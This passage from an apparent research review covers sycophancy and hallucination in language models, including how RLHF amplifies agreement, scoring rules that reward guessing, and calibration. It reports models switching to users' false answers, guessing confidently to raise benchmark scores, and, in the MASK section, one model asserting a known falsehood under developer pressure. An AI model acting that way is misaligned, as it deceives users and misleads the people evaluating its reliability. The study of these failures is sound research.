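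Better-chosen wrong answers would rule out many such shortcuts. In the ant task, every wrong position was the correct final position for another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether an answer was right. A probe given only the candidate answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Researchers could do the same for marriages by swapping spouses among people from the same country and period. If the probe kept its lead, matching names by nationality or era could not explain it.

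The comparison also favours the probe over the output-based scores, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas likelihood and P(True) were not fitted to any labels. Training a small classifier on the same labels to combine the output-based scores would show how much of the probe's lead comes from the activations and how much from the extra training.

Researchers can also change a model's activations in the direction that a probe associates with truth, and check whether this affects the correct completion more than a random one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a standardised effect of 0.439 for their own probe and 0.155 for the simplest common one. But another common probe scored 0.411 despite transferring poorly between topics. An effect on the output therefore shows that the model uses the information the probe finds, but not that this information is a general signal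 of truth.

In the most direct test, researchers would train two models on nearly identical text, leaving a set of arbitrary facts out of one corpus. They would then train a probe on each model, using other facts that both models had seen. If both probes ranked the withheld facts equally well, the ranking would have to come from clues in the questions and answers or from rules the probes had learned. If only the probe on the model that had seen the facts ranked them correctly, and that model still gave false answers, the knowledge would have come from the model.

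## How a user's stated belief shifts probability to a false answer

A model that answers a plain question correctly may switch to a false answer if the user suggests it. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured this by reading the token probabilities of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Some prompts began as a student might, by asking whether a particular option was right or by naming two options the student was considering. One question, whose right answer is B, gave these probabilities:

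| Option | No suggestion | "Is it C?" | "Either A or D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 63.7% | 1% | 0% |
| C | 20.7% | 98.9% | 0% |
| D | 14.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

Log-odds make such shifts easier to compare. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Asking about C raised its log-odds from −1.3 to 4.5, so its odds rose about 340-fold. But suggesting an answer did not always raise its probability. When the student was considering both A and D, only D's probability rose, perhaps because the model had given A almost no probability to begin with.

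The pattern in this illustrative question also appeared across the 14,042 exam questions in the test. Options generally became more probable when the student mentioned them and less probable when the student mentioned others. Options that started very close to 0% or 100% changed little. GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of the questions correctly without a suggestion. Mentioning the right option raised its accuracy by up to 14.7 points, and mentioning wrong ones lowered it by up to 15 points. It switched to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions, compared with 6.2% for the full GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

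A student who asks "Is it C?" mentions an option without claiming that it is right. Any mention of C might have had a similar effect, whoever made it, so these results don't show that the model was deferring to the student.

### The user's belief and anyone else's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by attributing the same belief to different people. They asked models to state the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal or an action being acceptable in a given country. One prompt gave nobody's opinion, a second said that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and a third said that the user believed it. The effect of the belief being the user's own is

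log-odds(user's belief) − log-odds(third party's belief).

The average shifts were:

| Model | Adding a third party's belief | Changing the third party to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 in log-odds would raise a probability to 76%, and a shift of 0.08 would raise it to 52%. In the two small Llama models, the shift appeared only when the belief was the user's. In GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the shift still appeared when the belief was a stranger's.

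The third-party prompt is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues expected it to hint at the user's own view, since a user who quotes only one opinion may well share it. If it does, the last column understates the user's effect. The models also gave these probabilities in words, so the sizes of the shifts can't be compared with those of the changes in GPT-4.1-nano's token probabilities. Many of the questions had no agreed answer, so the experiment measures movement towards a belief whether or not it is false.

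### How preference training can amplify agreement

The usual explanation for why models give extra weight to the user's belief is that developers train them on human approval. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* showed that assistants gave wrong answers when users suggested them, and abandoned right answers when users expressed doubt. It also showed that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

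Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference would make a model agree more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of post-training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, while limiting how far it moves from the model they started with. If this training works perfectly, the result is

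π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)).

Here π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of answer y after prompt x, and r is the reward. A larger β shifts more probability towards answers with high rewards. The starting model may already have had some post-training, despite the subscript "base".

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Suppose also that every agreeing answer has a reward higher than every correction by the same amount, Δr, and that βΔr = 2. Training multiplies the weight of agreement relative to correction by e², or about 7.4. The new probability of agreement is

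(0.20 × 7.4) / (0.20 × 7.4 + 0.80) ≈ 0.65.

The false answer was the less likely one before training and is now the more likely one. In log-odds, training has simply added 2.

Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a general condition. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The change in the probability of agreement is exactly

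Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. Agreement therefore grows if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than corrections do. In the example, the covariance is about 1.02 and Z is about 2.28, which gives the increase of 0.45.

When β is small, agreement grows if agreeing has a higher average reward than correcting. When β is large, a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while one correction in ten has a reward of 5 and the rest have 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 0.1 it rises slightly, from 20% to 20.6%. At β = 1, the few corrections with a reward of 5 gain so much probability that agreement falls to about 4%.

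The starting probability also matters. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, βΔr = 2 raises that to 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes. But βΔr = 5 would raise the same 1% to 60%, so a confident starting model doesn't always prevent amplification.

### From raters' preferences to rewards

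Training can amplify a reward for agreement but doesn't create one, so we still need to explain where the reward comes from. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The difference in reward therefore equals the log-odds of the preference. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.4. With a β of about 5, βΔr is about 2, so a mild preference among raters would be enough to produce the rise from 20% to 65%.

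Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average of these log-odds over all pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, this average equals the gap in mean reward. The average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 57% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

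Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having someone else rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but did not test this.

One study tested whether three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave higher rewards to answers that agreed with the user than to corrections. In each prompt, a user suggested an answer to a factual question or challenged the model's previous answer. A language model then wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. The reward models usually gave the corrections a higher average reward, but on roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing answers scored higher.

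That figure measures how often the gap favours agreement, not its size, so it can't be used to judge whether βΔr = 2 is realistic. Some of the gap may also exist because the reward models gave higher scores to an encouraging manner, since the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a false belief, as one asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

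A second experiment tested whether the reward gaps predict how often a model agrees with users. A different language model wrote N answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and less common on the others. The researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the answers, so the result mainly shows that the gaps carry over to answers written by another model. In a separate comparison of just one pair of models, the model agreed with users more often after RLHF than before it, as the theory predicts.

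### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward to r − λA on prompts that state a false belief. In the worked example, setting λ = Δr brings agreement back from 65% to exactly 20%. When rewards vary, the formula is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) for agreeing answers and corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is the closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

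The researchers did not train a model this way. This would require a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply a belief without stating it. Someone would also have to know which beliefs are false. The penalty removes only the increase due to RLHF, so the starting model would still agree with the false belief 20% of the time, and the theory doesn't explain why.

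### Updating on whatever is in the prompt

A model may shift toward a user's false belief because it gives weight to any claim in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this process is generally useful, but that it fails in factual sycophancy by giving a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. Their explanation differs from the idea that a model gives up a true answer to win approval.

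They tested four frontier models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. To each question they added a claim that a wrong option was right, choosing the wrong option that another language model rated most plausible. They then varied four things:

- **The source.** The same false claim moved models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a textbook or several independent sources than when the user made it. The user's word still counted for more than that of an unspecified friend or stranger.
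- **Its stated reliability.** Models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.
- **Conflict with the user.** When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.
- **The audience.** The user's false belief had about the same effect whether the answer would go to the user or only to a private grader.

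How a claim reached the model mattered less. A false answer returned by a lookup tool had an especially strong effect, but for most models the effect was nearly as strong when the user only said that the tool had returned it.

The audience test could have failed if the models had ignored the instructions about who would see the answer. To check this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad asked the models who would receive the answer. They also tested whether the models used this information by giving them a separate decision in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see the response.

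These results count against the idea that a model settles on one answer but gives the user another to please them. They don't rule out that the tendency to agree comes from training on human approval. In both conditions, the prompt stated that only factual correctness affected the model's score. But if RLHF has made agreement more likely after prompts that state a belief, that habit could persist when the user isn't watching and extend to beliefs attributed to experts. An explanation based on training is compatible with one based on how the trained model responds to a prompt, because training shapes those responses.

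Running the same source tests on a model before and after RLHF would help show how much each account explains. If training increased only the weight the model gives to the user's claims, this would support the approval account. If it increased the weight of every source equally, the user would have no special role. Users' claims influence models more than strangers' claims do, including in Atwell and colleagues' results, which suggests that updating on claims in general is not the whole explanation.

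### Removing the weights behind the shift

If deference to users is part of a general process, disabling it should also make a model less responsive to other sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by setting 1,000 weights in each to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

The researchers chose which weights to remove using 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user's false suggestion or unsupported doubt. For each weight w, they calculated −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the response. This estimates how much less likely the response would become if w were zero. They averaged this estimate over the examples, excluded the weights that seemed most important for ordinary questions and instructions, and removed those with the highest averages among the rest. None of the examples contained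 a claim from an expert, a textbook or a tool.

On new questions with the same kinds of prompts, the share of answers that changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' general abilities mostly stayed close to their original levels, and they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

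The models also became less responsive to reliable sources. These are the average increases in the log-odds of the answer that the prompt endorsed:

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
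| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The user gives wrong answers to questions the model first got right, and the reliable source gives right answers to questions the model first got wrong. In Llama, the intervention weakened useful corrections more than sycophancy. It reduced the shift towards the source's right answer by 53% and the shift towards the user's wrong answer by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% for right answers and 42% for wrong ones.

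The removed weights may partly support a simpler tendency to choose whichever option the prompt has just named. In Llama, pruning had much less effect when the user doubted the right answer without naming another. It reduced the loss of log-odds caused by the user's doubt by only 11%, from 3.33 to 2.97. But in Qwen the reduction was 39%, close to that for named wrong answers, so this explanation doesn't fit both models.

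Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the selected weights in Llama, and 30% in Qwen, had also been selected before. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples gave overlaps of about 85% and 70%, and selecting weights for factual recall gave about 1%. Agreeing with users and agreeing with reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but other weights may be specific to users' claims. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive validation of users' opinions, so these may have different causes.

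### The cost of a more stubborn model

A model can look less sycophantic because it rarely changes its answer for anyone. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users much better, but it also didn't adopt most of the credible source's suggestions. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between users and the credible source, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

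Opus 5 may have held its initial answers more firmly. To control for such differences between models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using instructions that warned only about the user's claims and, in the open models, activation steering. The models then adopted both the user's answer and the credible source's answer less often, and the two decreases were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

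Some instructions had wider drawbacks. Telling Llama to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct reduced the share of changed answers from 57.4% to 21.8%, well below the level that pruning achieved. But its accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Arvin used, also fell from 57.0% to 35.9%.

Training can also reduce the extra influence of a user's belief while increasing the influence of a third party's. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the probability estimates that were most consistent with its other estimates. The extra shift due to the belief being the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift due to a third party's belief rose from −0.04 to 0.66. A test that varied only the user's opinion would not have shown most of this change.

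A model may also avoid agreeing with a false belief by declining to answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao on 12,165 yes/no questions, which the models could answer with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones after the user stated a false belief, and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Its overall accuracy fell by no more than 5.2 points, so many other answers must have become correct. Some of the changes were probably due to variation between runs.

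Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 7.2 points when it was instructed to judge the facts independently, but the other two models did not improve. In some settings, these instructions turned more correct answers into "uncertain" ones. This would count as an improvement under a metric that measures only agreement with false beliefs, even though the user no longer gets the right answer.

### When a shift is an error

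A model usually cannot check whether a user is right, so changing to a false answer is not necessarily an error. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge a shift by the evidence available when the model makes it. By this standard, a model can reasonably accept a rare mistake from a normally reliable textbook, and it can be wrong to trust a mere guess that turns out to be correct. GPT-4.1-nano's higher accuracy after correct suggestions may therefore come from the same excessive trust as its lower accuracy after wrong ones.

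Atwell and colleagues apply a standard that needs no correct answers, by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The model first estimates the probability of an outcome X, and then how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule gives the probability that X should have after the evidence:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

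Suppose the model's estimates are P(X) = 0.4, P(E | X) = 0.6 and P(E | not X) = 0.3. Given E, it should assign X a probability of 0.57. If it states 0.70, and raises this to 0.80 when the user endorses X, its error grows from 0.13 to 0.23. But if it starts at 0.45 and moves to 0.55, its error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. Atwell and colleagues found that the user's belief increased the average error where models had already updated too much on the evidence, and reduced it where they had updated too little.

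The first of these results follows from arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high makes it less accurate. The standard also gives the user's opinion no weight, since the formula includes E but not the user's belief. It can show that the opinion moved a model away from its other estimates, but not whether the model should have given the opinion some weight.

We can calculate how much influence a user's stated belief should have by treating the user as a source with a known accuracy. Suppose there are four options, and the user picks the right one with probability s and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. By Bayes' rule, the user's choice should multiply the odds of that option by 3s/(1 − s). If the user guesses at random, s = 0.25 and the odds shouldn't change. The odds should triple if the user is right half the time, and be multiplied by 27 if the user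 is right 90% of the time.

In the example from GPT-4.1-nano, a stated belief in C from a student who is right half the time should raise C's probability from 20.7% to about 44%. The right answer, B, would fall from 63.7% to about 45% and stay just ahead. Instead, C rose to 98.9%, which would be reasonable only if the student were right about 99% of the time. A student asking for help is unlikely to be that accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's average shift of 5.59 towards a user's wrong answer implies nearly the same accuracy. These calculations assume that the token probabilities are well calibrated, although many post-trained models are overconfident.

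A smaller shift can be harder to judge, especially when the model's first answer is "uncertain". In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen with reasoning switched on changed 56.1% of its "uncertain" answers to the user's false one. If the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, even weak evidence from the user makes one of them the better guess. Whether it should give that guess or keep answering "uncertain" depends on how much the user probably knows and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

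## Post-training and the factual errors of deployed models

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why false answers persist through post-training, when developers could train them away.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on human or AI feedback makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their account is about a different kind of error, in which a model confidently answers a question it can't answer, such as an obscure person's birthday. After pretraining, the model puts most of the probability on false dates, but it could still learn to say it doesn't know.

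### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer earns 0.3 points on average under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, while abstaining earns none. Answering still earns more than abstaining if the chance is 3% or 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

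Imagine two models that both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 12 more right and 28 wrong, and scores about 72. A leaderboard based on these scores would rank the second model higher, although it makes about 28 false statements and the first makes none.

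Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than giving a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models also grade answers in several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a wrong but plausible answer as correct.

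This is why Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with starting too many replies with "Certainly", which one extra test can discourage because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores elsewhere. Abstaining, however, lowers its scores on nearly every major benchmark. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

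### Charging for errors

The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For the guess at 30% confidence, this gives:

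| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Earlier hallucination tests also had penalties but mostly left them out of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want them stated, because a cautious model does better under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so no single model can be best when the penalty is unstated. If the instructions state the threshold t, the best policy at every setting is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t, which they call behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at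 several thresholds. At t = 0.9, a model that follows the policy should answer fewer questions than at t = 0.5, and more than 90% of its answers should be right.

The proposal depends on the model estimating fairly accurately how likely its answers are to be correct. A model that gives a popular myth a 95% chance of being true will still repeat it at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The larger claim, that grading explains why hallucinations persist, is also less certain than the arithmetic behind the proposal. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Developers can reward abstention in training however public leaderboards score it, and some current models abstain often.

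### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects probabilities is a pair of histograms for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. They cover multiple-choice questions where the only possible responses are the letters A to D. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, but the match was worse afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast in many newer models.

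Kalai and colleagues attribute the calibration of base models to the pretraining loss, which post-training may replace with a reward. This change could harm calibration. Suppose, for example, that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, and the model has no way to tell the questions apart. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, a model that samples from the matching probabilities averages 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 points per question, while one that always picks A averages 0.40. The reward therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, although A is still right only 40% of the time.

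Developers limit how far this training can change the model, so the leading answer's probability would usually rise only part of the way to 1. Where it does reach 1, it no longer helps identify doubtful answers, because it is the same whether or not the model had good grounds for the answer. A true answer that used to come a close second then has a probability near zero. GPT-4's histograms don't show whether this mechanism caused the change. Human raters who prefer confident answers could have had a similar effect.

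Penalty scoring would not restore this kind of calibration. With a threshold of 0.5, the best response to every question in the example is "I don't know", again with a probability of 1. The model would stop giving false answers, but its token probabilities would be no more informative than before. A model can therefore choose well when to answer and still have badly calibrated likelihoods.

### Current models when abstentions count

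A few benchmarks do separate abstentions from errors. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It consists of factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each error therefore carries a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

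In the version launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. The definitions make it possible to work out the remaining figures for these two models:

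| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers and more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points. The two are level when an error costs a little over half a point, and at the 0.9 threshold, where it costs 9 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. (Both models might abstain more if the instructions announced such a penalty.)

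A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the benchmark, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. For the October 2026 version, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from about zero to 54 therefore probably understates the improvement.

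Anthropic's recent models seem to owe part of their high accuracy to answering more often. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first on the benchmark for accuracy but 15th for how rarely it hallucinated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

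If the net score barely changed, the extra right answers and the extra wrong ones nearly cancelled out. On a test scored only by accuracy, this change would count as progress. We would expect this pattern from Kalai and colleagues' argument, although the system card doesn't include an explanation of what in the training led to it.

The 57 for Mythos 5.1 and the 46 for Fable 5.1 are not comparable. Anthropic used only the public questions, before the harder version came out, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with a setting that can pass some requests to another model. Anthropic has since replaced both models, announcing the new versions on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

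### When different models make the same mistake

If errors were scattered at random, asking several models and taking the most common answer would remove most of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access and at temperature 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, scoring 0.905, and the least accurate model scored 0.577. None of the models that led AA-Omniscience in October 2026 were tested.

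When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, well below the best single model.

It matters whether models choose the same wrong option, because a right answer can win a vote without a majority. Suppose six models choose the right answer and nine choose wrong ones. If the nine split evenly over three wrong options, the right answer wins by six votes to three, but if eight of them choose the same option, it loses by eight votes to six.

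The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Still, the gain was much smaller than it could have been if the models' errors were independent. In that case, a majority of 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of questions.

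The 87% figure is hard to interpret because Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. If it is the chance that two failing models chose the same wrong option, random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would give 67% on average for a question that two models got wrong, and 100% for a question that only one did.

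The researchers describe these errors as shared misconceptions, but some have other causes. Some of the hardest questions refer to a document that the prompt didn't include. One depends on a 2024 court ruling that the researchers think is too recent for the models' training data. Another has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and all 15 models failed one question of each kind. In such cases, the models may have chosen the same option because it looked plausible, without having learned anything false about Colombian law.

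The researchers also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, even when they came from different companies. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right. With scores of 0.905 and 0.869, those two models had to give the same answer on at least 77% of the questions.

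On another 737 questions, the models wrote their own answers, and the highest correctness score was 0.451 out of 1. The score combines the facts an answer shares with an expert's reference answer and its general similarity to that answer, so it doesn't mean that 45% of answers were right. GPT-5.4 also judged a sample of 5,140 legal citations. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as citing a provision that doesn't exist. The share judged correct ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4 itself. Human reviewers who looked up each provision agreed with 91% of its verdicts on bad citations.

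Many of the worst scores were for the kinds of arbitrary facts that pretraining is least likely to teach, such as which magistrate wrote a particular ruling or which article of a recent statute sets out a requirement. The instructions added to the errors because they told the models to choose an option or cite a legal source and didn't offer "I don't know" as a response. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish errors the models would have made anyway from guesses that the format required.

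### What a written answer leaves out

Nearly all the evidence on deployed models is the text they wrote. Many providers don't expose token probabilities, so a false answer doesn't show where the true one ranked. The true answer might have had a probability of 0.49, against 0.51 for the false one, or a probability near 0. If a model at temperature 0 starts its response to a multiple-choice question with a single letter, that shows which letter it rated most probable, but not how large the lead was or which letter came second.

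A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a false statement did not come from ignorance. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from the developer's instructions. Developer instructions led Mythos 5.1 to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning identified the claim as false but treated the request as "low-harm". A tester who saw only the final answer might have mistaken the statement for a misconception.

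Researchers could settle the question of ranking for some of the models in the Colombian test, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, because anyone can download their weights. They could measure the probability these models give each of the four options and see whether the right one was usually a close second to the shared wrong option or got almost no probability.

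## What agreement among repeated samples shows

Even without access to a model's token probabilities, anyone can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. A method called self-consistency samples several responses at a temperature above zero, each with its own reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 responses raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

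Semantic entropy uses repeated samples to estimate whether an answer is wrong. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a second model checks whether each pair of responses imply each other, and responses that do so go into the same group. If pₖ is the share of responses in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Ten responses that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. If eight say "Canberra" and two say "Sydney", the entropy is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a variant that adds up the probabilities of the responses that share a meaning instead of counting those responses.

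Both methods assume that when a model doesn't know an answer, its guesses will vary from one sample to the next. If so, agreement is a sign that the answer is right.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.45 and the right answer 0.35, and spreads the other 0.20 evenly over 20 more wrong answers. A single sample is right 35% of the time. Voting makes this worse:

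| Samples in the vote | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 40 | about 24% |
| 100 | about 13% |
| 1,000 | about 0.02% |

On average, the wrong answer leads by a tenth of the votes. The right answer can still win a small vote by chance, but it hardly ever wins a large one. If the wrong answer's 0.45 probability were spread over dozens of different wrong answers, a vote among 40 samples would almost always pick the right answer, although a single sample would still be right only 35% of the time.

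The semantic entropy in this example is about 1.65, so a detector would probably flag the answer as doubtful. But the entropy would be the same if the probabilities of the wrong answer (0.45) and the right one (0.35) were swapped, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the model gave one wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the entropy would be close to zero and the detector would not flag the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that the original work on semantic entropy treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the one the method was meant to detect.

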